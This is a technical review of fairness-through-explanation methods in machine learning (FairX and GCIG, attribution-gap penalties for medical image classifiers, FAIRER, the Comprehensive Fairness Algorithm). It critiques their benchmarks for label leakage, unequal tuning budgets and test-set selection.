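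But scaling also makes the effect of the penalty harder to predict. For the applicant above, the scaled contributions are (0.76, 0.24) measured from the men's average and (0.84, 0.16) measured from the women's, a distance of 0.11. Halving the weight on income changes them to (0.62, 0.38) and (0.73, 0.27), a distance of 0.16. The penalty for this applicant rises even though the model now relies less on the feature that separates the groups.

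Applicants with incomes between the two averages have the opposite effect. At an income of 0.5, income counts against the applicant when measured from the average man and in their favour when measured from the average woman. The more weight income has, the more the two explanations conflict. If incomes follow a bell curve, this second effect should outweigh the first on average, so the penalty probably still discourages relying on features with large gaps, but less directly than the linear formula implies.

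Scaling also weakens the connection between the penalty and true positive rates. In the linear example, the two differences add up to 0.85, which is how much higher the bank scores the average man who repaid than the average woman who repaid. Without scaling, reducing the penalty to zero would close that gap, and a smaller gap in scores tends to mean a smaller gap in true positive rates. Once the explanations are scaled, they can have nearly the same proportions, and so a small penalty, while the scores stay far apart.

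### When the feature is a legitimate predictor

Comparing only people with the same true outcome does not protect legitimate predictors. Suppose 90% of high earners and 50% of low earners repay, whatever their sex, and that 60% of men but only 30% of women are high earners. High earners then make up 73% of the men who repaid and 44% of the women who repaid. Income is an equally good predictor for both sexes, but these shares still differ by 29 percentage points, and the penalty discourages the model from using income.

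According to the survey, GCIG targets features that produce group-dependent reasoning "without legitimate predictive justification", but nothing in its formula measures justification. Only the prediction loss, which rises as the model gives up useful information, counteracts the penalty, and the penalty weight determines the balance between them. At a high enough weight, the bank would start refusing male and female high earners who would have repaid, and lending to low earners who default.

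Whether that is acceptable depends on the same argument over societal bias, which the penalty can't settle because it treats income and the label "wife" the same way.

A developer who wants to have that argument doesn't need the penalty. They can subtract one group's average from the other's, separately for each outcome, which takes seconds and produces a list of gaps. Someone can then decide from the list to drop "wife" and keep income. FairX automates this decision, based on the size of gaps that the developer may never have looked at.

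### Results on four datasets

The researchers trained small neural networks on four datasets, with five splits of each. They compared FairX with an unconstrained network and five methods for fairer outcomes, and tuned each method separately. The table gives the unconstrained network first and FairX second. The equalized odds gap is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Dataset | F1 | Equalized odds gap | GCIG |
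|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.830 → 0.833 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.190 → 0.066 |
| COMPAS | 0.967 → 0.967 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.193 → 0.034 |
| Adult | 0.669 → 0.676 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.191 → 0.054 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.538 → 0.534 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.169 → 0.057 |

FairX cut GCIG by 65% to 82%, and F1 barely changed. Outcomes became much fairer only on German Credit, where the equalized odds gap also varied by about 0.1 between splits. The F1 of 0.833 there is barely above the 0.8235 that a network would get by approving everyone. On Adult, GCIG fell by 72% but the equalized odds gap did not change, even though the loss included a penalty on it. One competing method, which trains under a fairness constraint, reduced the Adult gap to 0.061, with an F1 of 0.627.

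FairX scored far better on GCIG than any other method, but it was the only one trained on GCIG. Wang and colleagues' evidence was more convincing because they trained on plain gradients and then checked the result with SHAP. FairX has no equivalent check. The researchers could have used GPF, EDiff or their own measure of whether explanations are equally stable across groups, introduced in *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026). Their survey also argues that audits after training cannot certify procedural fairness, which is awkward because the evidence for FairX is a score computed on trained networks.

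Two of the rival methods have GCIG scores that are hard to explain, including Hardt and colleagues' method of separate thresholds. This method doesn't change the network's output score, so its GCIG should match that of the underlying network. But its GCIG was 0.248 on Adult, against 0.191 for the unconstrained network, and 0.116 on Bank Marketing, against 0.169. Tuning may have produced a different underlying network. If so, ordinary retraining can change GCIG by more than 0.05. FairX's reductions of 0.11 to 0.16 are larger than that, but not by a huge margin.

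The other method alters the features before training so that their distributions are more similar across groups. This should shrink the gaps between group averages and therefore, according to the linear formula, lower GCIG. On the Adult dataset, however, GCIG rose to 0.255, the highest score in the study. The alteration ignores the true outcome, so gaps could remain between groups among people with the same outcome, but the result is another reason not to rely too heavily on the linear case.

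### Outcome gaps and explanation gaps

The researchers also tested whether models with fairer outcomes have more consistent explanations. They trained 140 models, one for each combination of seven methods, four datasets and five splits. Across these models, the correlation between the equalized odds gap and GCIG was 0.244. Squaring this shows that the outcome gap accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in GCIG. Controlling for F1 made no difference.

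The correlation between GCIG and the outcome gap was 0.383 on German Credit and 0.263 on Bank Marketing, and close to zero on Adult (−0.018) and COMPAS (−0.117). Only the German Credit correlation was statistically significant, and even its p-value (0.023) was calculated as if models trained on overlapping records were independent. On COMPAS, most of the methods had the same outcome gap, so there was little variation for GCIG to correlate with.

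The researchers conclude that the two measures capture partly different things, and that equalizing error rates does not guarantee consistent explanations. The second conclusion is well supported. The first is weaker evidence for GCIG than it looks, because a very noisy measure would also correlate poorly with outcomes. The 140 models also include the FairX networks, which the researchers trained to have low GCIG.

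### An F1 of 0.967 on COMPAS

Reoffending is hard to predict, yet an F1 of 0.967 would correspond to an accuracy of roughly 97% if about half of the defendants reoffend. Wang and colleagues also used 6,172 COMPAS records and a small neural network, and they reached about 68% accuracy with or without an explanation penalty.

The two studies used different inputs. Wang and colleagues used 7 features, while Popoola and Sheppard used 18 without identifying them. Splitting categories into separate columns would increase the count, but it adds no information and could not raise accuracy by almost 30 points.

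A more likely cause is an input column that reveals the outcome being predicted. The documentation of mlr3fairness, a software package for fairness research, describes a COMPAS file with 6,172 records. One column records whether police rearrested the person at any time, and another records whether the rearrest happened within two years. Either can be the target. If a researcher predicts the second and forgets to remove the first, the model's inputs already contain most of the answer.

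Suppose that 94 of every 100 people who were ever rearrested were rearrested within two years. A model that copied the column for rearrest at any time would have an F1 of 188/194, or 0.97. It would catch everyone rearrested within two years in both groups, so its equalized odds gap would be small. Almost any training method would also arrive at the same predictions. The published results fit this pattern, since five of the seven methods have an F1 of 0.967 and a gap of 0.023, with identical standard deviations. This doesn't prove a leak, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits as well.

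Other papers report similarly high scores. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) describes a COMPAS model with 93% accuracy that uses only two columns, "event" and "end", whose names suggest that they record what happened to people afterwards. In *MESD* (2026), also by Popoola and Sheppard, an unconstrained network has an F1 of 0.988 on a recidivism dataset. They attribute the high scores to the dataset's "near-perfect separability", which should have been a warning.

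A leak would distort GCIG as well as F1. Everyone rearrested within two years would have a 1 in the leaked column, and so would both of their reference points. The distance from either reference point in that column would be zero, so the column's contribution would also be zero, even though it decides the prediction. Scaling would then inflate the contributions of the minor columns. Training could change those contributions without changing any decisions, which would explain why COMPAS has both the largest fall in GCIG and no change in F1.

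COMPAS would be a poor test even without a leak. The mlr3fairness documentation advises against using it to benchmark new fairness methods, citing *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which found many measurement biases and errors in datasets of this kind.

### Removing one penalty at a time

To see what each penalty contributes, the researchers trained four versions of the network. They did this only on COMPAS.

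| Loss | AUC | F1 | Equalized odds gap | GCIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| With outcome penalty | 0.800 | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| With GCIG penalty | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

The network trained for prediction alone has a GCIG of 0.030 here. In the main results, the unconstrained network on the same dataset has a GCIG of 0.193, more than six times as high, and FairX has 0.034. So a network with no penalty did slightly better here than FairX did in the main results. The cause might be different settings or a different version of the formula. If it is the settings, they matter far more than the penalty does.

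In the table, adding the GCIG penalty alone lowered GCIG by only about 6%, compared with 82% for FairX in the main results. By contrast, when Popoola and Sheppard later added the CEC penalty alone on German Credit, their measure fell from 0.578 to 0.233, although that network may have approved everyone.

The researchers emphasise that the two penalties together lowered GCIG by 24%, from 0.030 to 0.023, and they repeat the figure in their survey as a sign that the two aims support each other. But this difference of 0.007 could easily be chance, because FairX's GCIG on COMPAS had a standard deviation of 0.006 across splits in the main results. The outcome penalty also didn't change the equalized odds gap, so there is no obvious way it could have helped lower GCIG.

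The AUC figure of 0.800 must be wrong, because a network with an F1 of 0.974 on a dataset split roughly in half makes so few mistakes at its threshold that its AUC has to be above 0.9.

The researchers also varied each penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 on COMPAS and found that performance stayed stable. They suggest that FairX therefore does not need precise tuning. But if one column determines nearly every prediction, performance should be stable at any weight. They report no such test on Adult or Bank Marketing, where the F1 scores are believable and a badly chosen weight could hurt the results.

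## Penalising group differences that cancel out in the prediction

FairX and the other penalties described so far compare how much each input feature, such as income, contributes to a score. This works poorly for images, where the inputs are pixels and the same pixel may show a mole in one photograph and healthy skin in the next. In *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) instead compare the contributions of features that the network has learned. They also give a short proof that two groups can have the same average score even though the contributions behind it differ widely.

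### How contributions cancel

Many image classifiers have two parts. The encoder, a large nonlinear network, turns an image x into a list of D numbers, known as its representation. The final layer multiplies each number z_k by a weight w_k and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k z_k$$

The contribution of feature k is φ_k = w_k z_k, so the contributions and the constant b add up exactly to the score.

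Now compare women who have skin cancer with everyone who has skin cancer. Let Δ_k be the women's average contribution from feature k minus the average for everyone. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and b is the same for all patients, so the gap in average score is the sum of the gaps in the contributions:

$$\Delta^{\text{out}} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \Delta_k \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \left|\Delta^{\text{out}}\right| \le \sum_{k=1}^{D} \left|\Delta_k\right|$$

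The left side of the inequality is the output gap and the right side is the attribution gap. The output gap can be much smaller because positive and negative differences offset each other. Özbulak and colleagues measure how much of the attribution gap disappears in this way with a cancellation ratio:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\left|\Delta^{\text{out}}\right|}{\sum_k \left|\Delta_k\right|}$$

Here are three invented networks with two features each:

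| Gap in feature 1 | Gap in feature 2 | Output gap | Attribution gap | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| +0.1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

An outcome penalty would favour the first network, which has no output gap, while a penalty on the attribution gap would favour the second. Moving from the first network to the second lowers the attribution gap from 0.8 to 0.15 but raises the output gap from 0 to 0.05, so reducing one gap can increase the other. However, the output gap can never exceed the attribution gap, so a network with an attribution gap of zero has no output gap either.

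The third network has the best cancellation ratio and the worst output gap. Özbulak and colleagues therefore use the ratio only as a diagnostic and do not train on it.

The final layer applies the same weights to everyone, so a gap in contributions does not mean that it treats the groups differently. Each Δ_k is the weight w_k multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages of feature k. The linear case of FairX had the same structure, but there the data fixed the group averages. With an encoder, training can close a gap either by reducing the weight or by changing the encoder until the feature has the same average in each group.

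### The joint loss and the experiment

Özbulak and colleagues add the attribution gap to a loss that already contains an outcome penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{out}}\,L_{\text{out}} + \lambda_{\text{attr}}\,\frac{L_{\text{attr}}}{D}$$

L_attr is the attribution gap averaged over every combination of group and true outcome. With two sexes and two diagnoses, there are four combinations. Dividing by D stops the penalty from growing with the number of features.

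This penalty should require much less computation than the earlier ones. The contributions are available as soon as the network has scored an image, so training needs neither double backpropagation nor the many steps of Integrated Gradients.

The researchers tested the loss on two medical tasks. The first was to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign in HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. The second was to detect glaucoma in Harvard-GF, a set of maps showing the thickness of the retina's nerve layer, with race (Asian, Black or white) as the protected attribute. For each task they adapted DINOv2-Small, an encoder already trained on a large collection of images.

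The researchers trained networks with each of three existing outcome penalties, MeanEodd, Fairret and DiffEodd, both alone and with the attribution penalty added. All three are smooth stand-ins for the equalized odds gap. Each outcome penalty had five possible weights, as did the attribution penalty, so each joint method had 25 settings. Including an unconstrained network and an attribution-only method, there were 96 settings in all. The researchers trained each one five times on each of two datasets, for a total of 960 models.

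### Measuring a whole family of models

Different penalty weights produce different compromises between accuracy and fairness, so comparing one model from each method can mislead. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing all the models a method can produce in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework*. One of their measures is hypervolume, which comes from optimisation with several goals.

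Suppose a method produces model A, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and an equalized odds gap of 0.10, and model B, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 and a gap of 0.04. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of sick people and the share of healthy people whom a model classifies correctly. Neither model beats the other on both measures, so both lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model in the family beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

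Hypervolume is the area between this frontier and a deliberately bad point, here a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a gap of 1. Model A covers a rectangle of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and Model B adds a strip of 0.26 × 0.06 = 0.0156, for a total of 0.2856. A perfect model would cover 0.5.

| Dataset | Outcome penalty | Hypervolume alone | With attribution penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | MeanEodd | 0.2450 | 0.2622 | 7.02% |
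| Skin lesions | Fairret | 0.2502 | 0.2540 | 1.49% |
| Skin lesions | DiffEodd | 0.2335 | 0.2581 | 10.57% |
| Glaucoma | MeanEodd | 0.2474 | 0.2577 | 4.14% |
| Glaucoma | Fairret | 0.2496 | 0.2552 | 2.24% |
| Glaucoma | DiffEodd | 0.2528 | 0.2593 | 2.58% |

The attribution penalty raised hypervolume in all six comparisons. The unconstrained network had the lowest hypervolume, 0.2254 for skin lesions and 0.2394 for glaucoma. For a model with an equalized odds gap of 0.10, the smallest gain in the table is equivalent to raising balanced accuracy by about 0.4 points, and the largest to raising it by 2.7 points.

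The skin lesion results also depend on the cut-off. The researchers measured hypervolume by counting a lesion as classified malignant when a network's predicted probability exceeded 0.5. Only about 14% of the lesions are malignant, so a network trained for prediction alone will often give a malignant lesion a probability below 0.5. When the researchers let the cut-off vary, the best MeanEodd models averaged a balanced accuracy of 82.34% and a gap of 5.52 points. A single model with those figures would have a hypervolume of about 0.31, compared with 0.2450 for the whole MeanEodd family at the fixed cut-off. These figures overstate what a hospital could expect, because the researchers chose the varying cut-offs on the test data. Still, moving the cut-off probably matters more here than adding the attribution penalty, and it requires no retraining.

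### Twenty-five settings against five

Each joint method had 25 chances to produce a good model, while its rival had five. Adding models to a set can never lower its hypervolume (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020, *The Hypervolume Indicator*). This rule doesn't strictly apply here, because the 25 joint settings don't include the rival's five, which have no attribution penalty, but some come close. The smallest attribution weight was 1, and DINOv2-Small normally represents an image with 384 numbers, so an attribution gap of 0.4 would add only about 0.001 to the loss. Five of the joint settings are therefore probably near-copies of the rival's five, and the other 20 are extra attempts.

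Trying more settings tends to raise the best score even if the penalty has no effect. If settings differed only by chance and their scores followed a bell curve, the best of five would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25 would average 1.97. The advantage here is probably smaller, because the settings share training data and some weights were too extreme to be useful. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning* found a similar effect for systems that learn to choose actions. Across its 160,000 training runs, the best score kept rising as the researchers tried more settings, and the ranking of methods depended on how many they tried.

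Özbulak and colleagues report that all six gains have 95% confidence intervals above zero, calculated by resampling the test data 10,000 times and rebuilding the frontiers each time. Resampling does not correct the imbalance, because every resample still compares 25 settings with five. It may add to the imbalance, since it introduces more noise and the larger family has more chances to benefit from that noise. The published intervals look consistent with this, as all six gains lie below the midpoint of their interval. For example, the gain of 0.0038 for Fairret on skin lesions has an interval from 0.0006 to 0.0255.

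The researchers could use the models they already have to make an even comparison. They would fix the attribution weight at one value chosen in advance and compare the resulting five settings with the rival method's five. The attribution-only method also had five settings, but the researchers do not report its hypervolume. They report only that every method beat the unconstrained network.

That network also had a single setting, a fifth as many as the method compared with it, so tuning might easily explain a gain of a few per cent. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned the unconstrained network as carefully as its competitors. On HAM10000, with age as the protected attribute, only 4 of 13 other methods then had a higher AUC, and across seven image datasets most fairness methods did not reliably beat it. Ganesh,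 Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, found that most of the seven methods they tested on tabular data, including DiffEodd, achieved similar compromises once tuned.

### Choosing models on the test data

In a second analysis, Özbulak and colleagues looked for the fairest model each method could produce without losing much accuracy. They picked the setting and cut-off with the smallest equalized odds gap among those with balanced accuracy no more than one point below the best unconstrained result. The table gives the outcome penalty alone first and the joint method second.

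| Dataset and outcome penalty | Equalized odds gap (points) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Attribution gap | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, MeanEodd | 5.52 → 4.20 | 82.34 → 82.20 | 0.427 → 0.178 | 0.735 → 0.347 |
| Skin lesions, Fairret | 5.90 → 3.79 | 82.40 → 82.00 | 0.457 → 0.263 | 0.631 → 0.446 |
| Skin lesions, DiffEodd | 5.99 → 3.67 | 82.05 → 82.09 | 0.376 → 0.216 | 0.775 → 0.440 |
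| Glaucoma, MeanEodd | 8.30 → 6.09 | 77.13 → 77.51 | 0.298 → 0.054 | 0.732 → 0.460 |
| Glaucoma, Fairret | 8.34 → 7.17 | 78.02 → 78.32 | 0.292 → 0.098 | 0.680 → 0.291 |
| Glaucoma, DiffEodd | 7.20 → 6.55 | 77.36 → 77.58 | 0.266 → 0.049 | 0.825 → 0.438 |

The equalized odds gap fell by between 9.0% and 38.7%, and balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. But the researchers made their selection on the same test data they used to report the results. For the skin lesions, they chose a new setting and cut-off for each of the five test sets. A hospital has to choose before it knows how a model will perform on future patients. The researchers accurately describe the analysis as a measure of what each method can attain, but the search again favours the method with more settings.

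Tan and colleagues found that such choices can be unreliable. They sorted models by whether they helped both groups, traded one group's accuracy for the other's, harmed both or widened the gap. They chose the models on validation data and checked them on test data. For GapReg, a method that penalises outcome gaps in the loss, the model fell into the same category on validation and test data for only two of seven datasets.

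The glaucoma results also rest on few patients. According to *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025), Harvard-GF's test set has 900 people, and the three racial groups are equally large in the dataset as a whole. If each group has 300 people in the test set and half of them have glaucoma, each group's true positive rate depends on 150 people, and one patient changes it by 0.7 points. The improvement for DiffEodd, from 7.20 to 6.55, is about that size. Even a model with an underlying detection rate of 78% in every group would, on average, show a difference of nearly 6 points between the highest and lowest rates by chance. Comparing two methods on the same patients removes some of this noise, but it is still hard to tell whether any of these gaps reflects a real disparity.

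The attribution gap falls by a larger amount, between 42.5% and 82.0%, as it should when training penalises it. The fall in the cancellation ratio is more informative, because a network can't lower the ratio simply by shrinking all its scores.

However, the ratio and the attribution gap also show how the average scores changed, because the output gap equals the attribution gap multiplied by 1 − C. For DiffEodd on skin lesions, the output gap was roughly 0.376 × 0.225 = 0.085 without the attribution penalty and 0.216 × 0.560 = 0.121 with it. The average scores of men and women moved further apart while the equalized odds gap fell by 38.7%. With MeanEodd the output gap barely changed, and in the other four comparisons it fell. These results are approximate because the published figures are averages over several models, but they suggest that bringing average scores closer together is not the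 main reason for the fairer error rates on skin lesions. Error rates depend on how many people fall on each side of the cut-off, and the researchers chose the cut-off to make those rates as equal as possible.

### An earlier attempt to align the inside of a network

In earlier work, *FAIRER*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared groups inside a network by asking whether each internal weight matters equally for both groups. They measured how much the prediction loss for each group changes when that weight is removed. If removing it makes predictions much worse for men but hardly affects those for women, the network relies on it mainly for men.

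Removing every weight in turn would take too long, so Li and colleagues estimate its influence as (g_k w_k)², where g_k is the derivative of the group's loss with respect to the weight w_k. This gives a list of influences for each group in each layer, c_l. The training loss rewards similar lists:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{out}} - \beta \sum_{l} \cos\left(c_l^{\text{men}},\, c_l^{\text{women}}\right)$$

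The cosine is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions.

Li and colleagues gave the method about as many settings as its rivals. On the Adult dataset they set β to a tenth of λ, so there was only one weight to vary and both methods had five settings. They did the same on COMPAS, where their networks had believable scores:

| Penalty weight (λ) | Parity gap, outcome penalty alone | With alignment | Average precision, outcome penalty alone | With alignment |
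|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.104 | 0.637 | 0.639 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.033 | 0.635 | 0.637 |
| 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.634 | 0.635 |

Average precision measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Alignment reduced the gap at every weight without reducing average precision. This is a fairer test than comparing 25 settings against five, although the gains are modest and a slightly larger λ might have achieved some of them.

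Alignment did little without an outcome penalty, reducing the parity gap on Adult only from 0.16 to 0.14. The outcome penalty alone nearly aligned the groups' influences inside the network. As its weight rose from 0 to 0.6, the difference between those influences fell from 0.624 to 0.039. Özbulak and colleagues still found plenty of cancellation in networks with outcome penalties, but they measured contributions to the score, whereas Li and colleagues measured effects on the loss.

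The older method also requires a lot of computation because it needs derivatives of derivatives. With an equalized odds penalty, training on Adult took 30.1 seconds instead of 15.0. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, it took 3,278 seconds instead of 866. In a larger network, the researchers aligned only the last two layers because aligning all of them was too difficult.

### What a contribution could tell a doctor

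A loan applicant can understand that her debts lowered her score, but a patient would learn nothing, and a dermatologist little, from hearing that feature 217 contributed −0.3 to a cancer score. The encoder's features have no names, and nobody designed them to match anything visible on the skin.

Individual features may not be the right units to compare. Take the first invented network, with gaps of +0.4 and −0.4, and suppose both features have a weight of 1. The score is then z₁ + z₂, apart from the constant. An engineer could replace the two features with their sum, u = z₁ + z₂, and their difference, v = z₁ − z₂, giving u a weight of 1 and v a weight of 0. Every patient would get the same score as before, but the attribution gap would fall from 0.8 to 0, because the average of u is the same in both groups and v doesn't affect the score.

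The same construction works for any linear final layer. If one feature is the weighted sum itself, the attribution gap equals the output gap and nothing cancels. The cancellation ratio therefore depends on how the encoder divides information among features, as well as on how the classifier behaves. This is less of a problem for a bank, which has good reasons to keep income and debt separate.

Researchers who study DINOv2 often look for units other than single neurons. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes single neurons as a natural first attempt at finding concepts in a network, but uses sparse autoencoders, which search for recurring patterns across many neurons. Measuring gaps between groups in such patterns might be more meaningful, though someone would still have to work out what each pattern represents.

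Another option is to use features that doctors already recognise. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) found that a relatively small but varied set of clinical concepts is enough for a coarse diagnosis of skin conditions. If a linear final layer used such concepts, the proof would still hold, and each gap would correspond to a named clinical concept. For example, a hospital might find that colour contributed 0.4 more for women with cancer than for cancer patients overall, and border shape 0.4 less.

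A dermatologist could then ask whether the disease looks different in women or the network has learned something false. The attribution penalty can't distinguish these possibilities. It compares people with the same diagnosis, but a diagnosis of glaucoma covers both early and advanced disease. If one group's patients were diagnosed later, thinning of the nerve layer should contribute more to their scores. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026), an audit of screening for diabetic eye disease, addresses this by also comparing groups within each grade of severity. Özbulak and colleagues' loss included only a yes-or-no diagnosis, so their penalty would discourage a network from using a real difference in severity.

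## Equalising the quality of explanations across groups

The penalties described so far push a model to give different groups similar explanations. Two other methods aim to make the explanations equally good for each group. A bank that judged men mainly on income and women mainly on education could satisfy either method, as long as the explanations described its reasons equally well for both groups.

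The quality of an explanation can mean its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the model does, or its plausibility, which is how closely it matches the reasons people give. Suppose a model flags a post as hateful because it contains the word "Muslim" and ignores the insult that follows. An explanation that highlights "Muslim" has high fidelity but low plausibility, and would show a moderator that the model is faulty. One that highlights the insult has high plausibility but low fidelity, and would hide the fault.

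Fidelity and plausibility are hard to build into a loss. Researchers often measure fidelity by counting decisions that change and plausibility by ranking words, and neither measure changes smoothly during training. Both methods instead penalise differences between groups in the network's representation of each person or post, in the hope that this will also shrink the quality gap.

### The Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm

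The older method, from Zhao, Wang and Derr's *Fairness and Explainability* (2023), compares the quality of explanations across groups. They chose this over comparing content directly because explanations vary for many reasons, and it takes expert knowledge to judge which differences are unfair. Comparing quality avoids the need for that judgment.

There are two measures of the quality gap, and both treat the top K per cent of explanations, ranked by quality, as high quality. The ratio gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women who receive high-quality explanations. The value gap is the difference in average quality between the men's and the women's high-quality explanations. Suppose a bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and K is 50. If the top 100 explanations belong to 60 men and 40 women, the ratio gap is 0.20. If those men's explanations average 0.9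 on quality and those women's average 0.8, the value gap is 0.10.

Quality here means a simple form of fidelity, measured by setting the explainer's top-ranked feature to zero and checking whether the prediction is still correct. An explanation scores 1 if a correct prediction becomes wrong, 0 if the prediction doesn't change and −1 if a wrong prediction becomes right. The man in the loan example had a loan score of 0.5, with 0.9 from income. Without income, his loan score would be −0.4 and the bank would refuse him. If he is creditworthy, that refusal would be wrong, so his explanation scores 1.

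An applicant with a score of 2.0, of which 0.9 also comes from income, would still get the loan without the income contribution. His explanation scores 0 even though it is just as accurate. The measure therefore depends partly on how close people are to the cut-off, and two groups can have a quality gap simply because one has more borderline cases. Explanations can also receive only three possible scores, so many tie, and the list of top explanations can depend on how the program breaks ties.

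The loss contains two distances between the groups:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left[D(H_{\text{men}}, H_{\text{women}}) + D(H^{m}_{\text{men}}, H^{m}_{\text{women}})\right]$$

H denotes the representations of a group's original records, and H^m denotes those of the same records with each person's top feature hidden. Both distances compare people with the same true outcome. For D, Zhao and colleagues mainly use the sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects the representations onto lines in random directions, sorts each group along each line and averages the squared differences between people of the same rank. If three men land at 1, 3 and 5 on a line and three women at 2, 4 and 6, each squared difference is 1, and so is the average.

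Fidelity compares the network's prediction before and after hiding a feature. If creditworthy men and women have the same representations before hiding and the same representations after, the network will be right equally often for both groups at each stage, so their average fidelity will match. But this holds only among people with the same outcome. Suppose average fidelity is 0.3 for people who repay and 0.1 for people who default, whatever their sex. If 60% of men and 40% of women repay, the average is 0.22 for men and 0.18 for women, so a gap remains.

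Explanations have little influence on this loss. The explainer only picks which feature to hide, and the rest of the loss compares representations. The first distance is an ordinary outcome penalty and involves no explanation. Zhao and colleagues built this outcome penalty into the explanation penalty, then presented the drop in outcome bias as a result of reducing procedural bias.

### Better outcomes, similar quality gaps

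Zhao and colleagues tested the method on German Credit, on 18,876 records of defendants released on bail, and on the mathematics and Portuguese grades of 649 school students. The protected attribute was race in the bail data and sex in the other two datasets. The table compares an unconstrained network with one trained by their method. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Ratio gap | Value gap |
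|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 83.5 → 87.2 | 6.1 → 1.2 | 4.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.7 |
| German Credit | 63.3 → 70.0 | 39.8 → 7.2 | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.9 → 12.9 |
| Portuguese | 89.6 → 89.8 | 2.1 → 1.0 | 8.7 → 4.7 | 4.4 → 4.7 |
| Mathematics | 88.6 → 91.0 | 2.1 → 4.6 | 9.6 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 4.0 |

The ratio gap fell on three datasets and more than doubled on German Credit. The value gap fell only on mathematics, by 0.2 points. Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs. On mathematics, for example, the value gap had a standard deviation of about 5 points.

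The researchers emphasise an overall score, which is average predictive performance minus the average outcome gap and the average explanation gap. It rose on every dataset, by 12.7 points on average. Smaller outcome gaps account for 10.0 of those points and better predictions for 2.7. Explanation gaps account for none, because their increase on German Credit cancelled the reductions elsewhere. Without German Credit, the score rose by 7.4 points on average, and smaller explanation gaps account for 1.6 of those.

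The improvement on German Credit is doubtful for another reason. A bank would get 70% accuracy by approving everyone, and the network's AUC fell from 66.8% to 60.9%, so it became worse at ranking applicants by risk. The longer 2022 version of *Fairness and Explainability* reports that the search always picked the largest available penalty weight, 10, on German Credit, and weights between 0.001 and 0.1 on the other datasets.

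The researchers didn't report retraining the network without the second distance, which they would have to do to find out whether the explanation part of the penalty has any effect. They varied the distance function, on the defendants' data only, and all four versions had better overall scores than the other methods. However, one of them, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, had a larger ratio gap than the unconstrained network (5.5 against 4.5). The researchers also varied the penalty weight. On the defendants' data, the explanation gaps fell as the weight rose, but they followed no clear pattern elsewhere.

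The second distance may be unnecessary. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty, which the paper's text describes as the first distance alone, to two networks that learn from graphs, such as records linked by similarity. Both the outcome gaps and the explanation gaps shrank.

However, making outcomes fairer does not always narrow the gap in explanation quality between groups. On German Credit, two standard methods for fairer outcomes cut the parity gap to 24.6 and 20.5 points, but their value gaps were 23.6 and 16.7, compared with 8.9 for the unconstrained network.

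### A depression detector that finds no depression

Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR_XAI*, tried a penalty inspired by this method on networks that detect depression from recorded interviews. They kept the initials CFA but renamed it the Counterfactual Fairness Algorithm. Their version instead uses Integrated Gradients to find features that matter for the prediction and correlate strongly with gender, and penalises the network for relying on them. This is closer to Wang and colleagues' second repair than to Zhao's distances.

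The networks combined a transcript, processed by one of two small vision-language models (Qwen2-VL or Phi-3.5-Vision), with measurements of the voice and face. The test set had 56 people, 17 of them with depression. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.5, every network predicted "not depressed" for everyone. The gap in true positive rates between men and women was zero because the networks detected no cases of depression in either group.

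The useless networks, which never found a case of depression, had an accuracy of 69.6% because that share of the test set did not have depression. The unpenalised networks scored 60.7% and 62.5%, so someone who looked only at accuracy and the fairness gap would have chosen a useless network. The failure was visible in the F1 score, which was zero. Chiang and colleagues recommend rejecting any fairness gain that coincides with such a collapse.

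The penalty may not be the only reason networks collapsed to a single answer. Before adding it, the researchers had trained 14 networks on different combinations of text, voice and face, and two of them had already collapsed. The experiment also tested only two weights and used a different penalty from Zhao and colleagues', so it is weak evidence about their original method.

Chiang and colleagues also applied the ratio gap to written explanations from vision-language models, counting an explanation as high quality if it cited valid clinical signs from the prompt. On a second dataset of coaching sessions, they told the models to reason step by step and ignore demographic factors. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the ratio gap between white and non-white participants fell from 0.940 to 0.414, but its diagnoses became slightly worse than chance.

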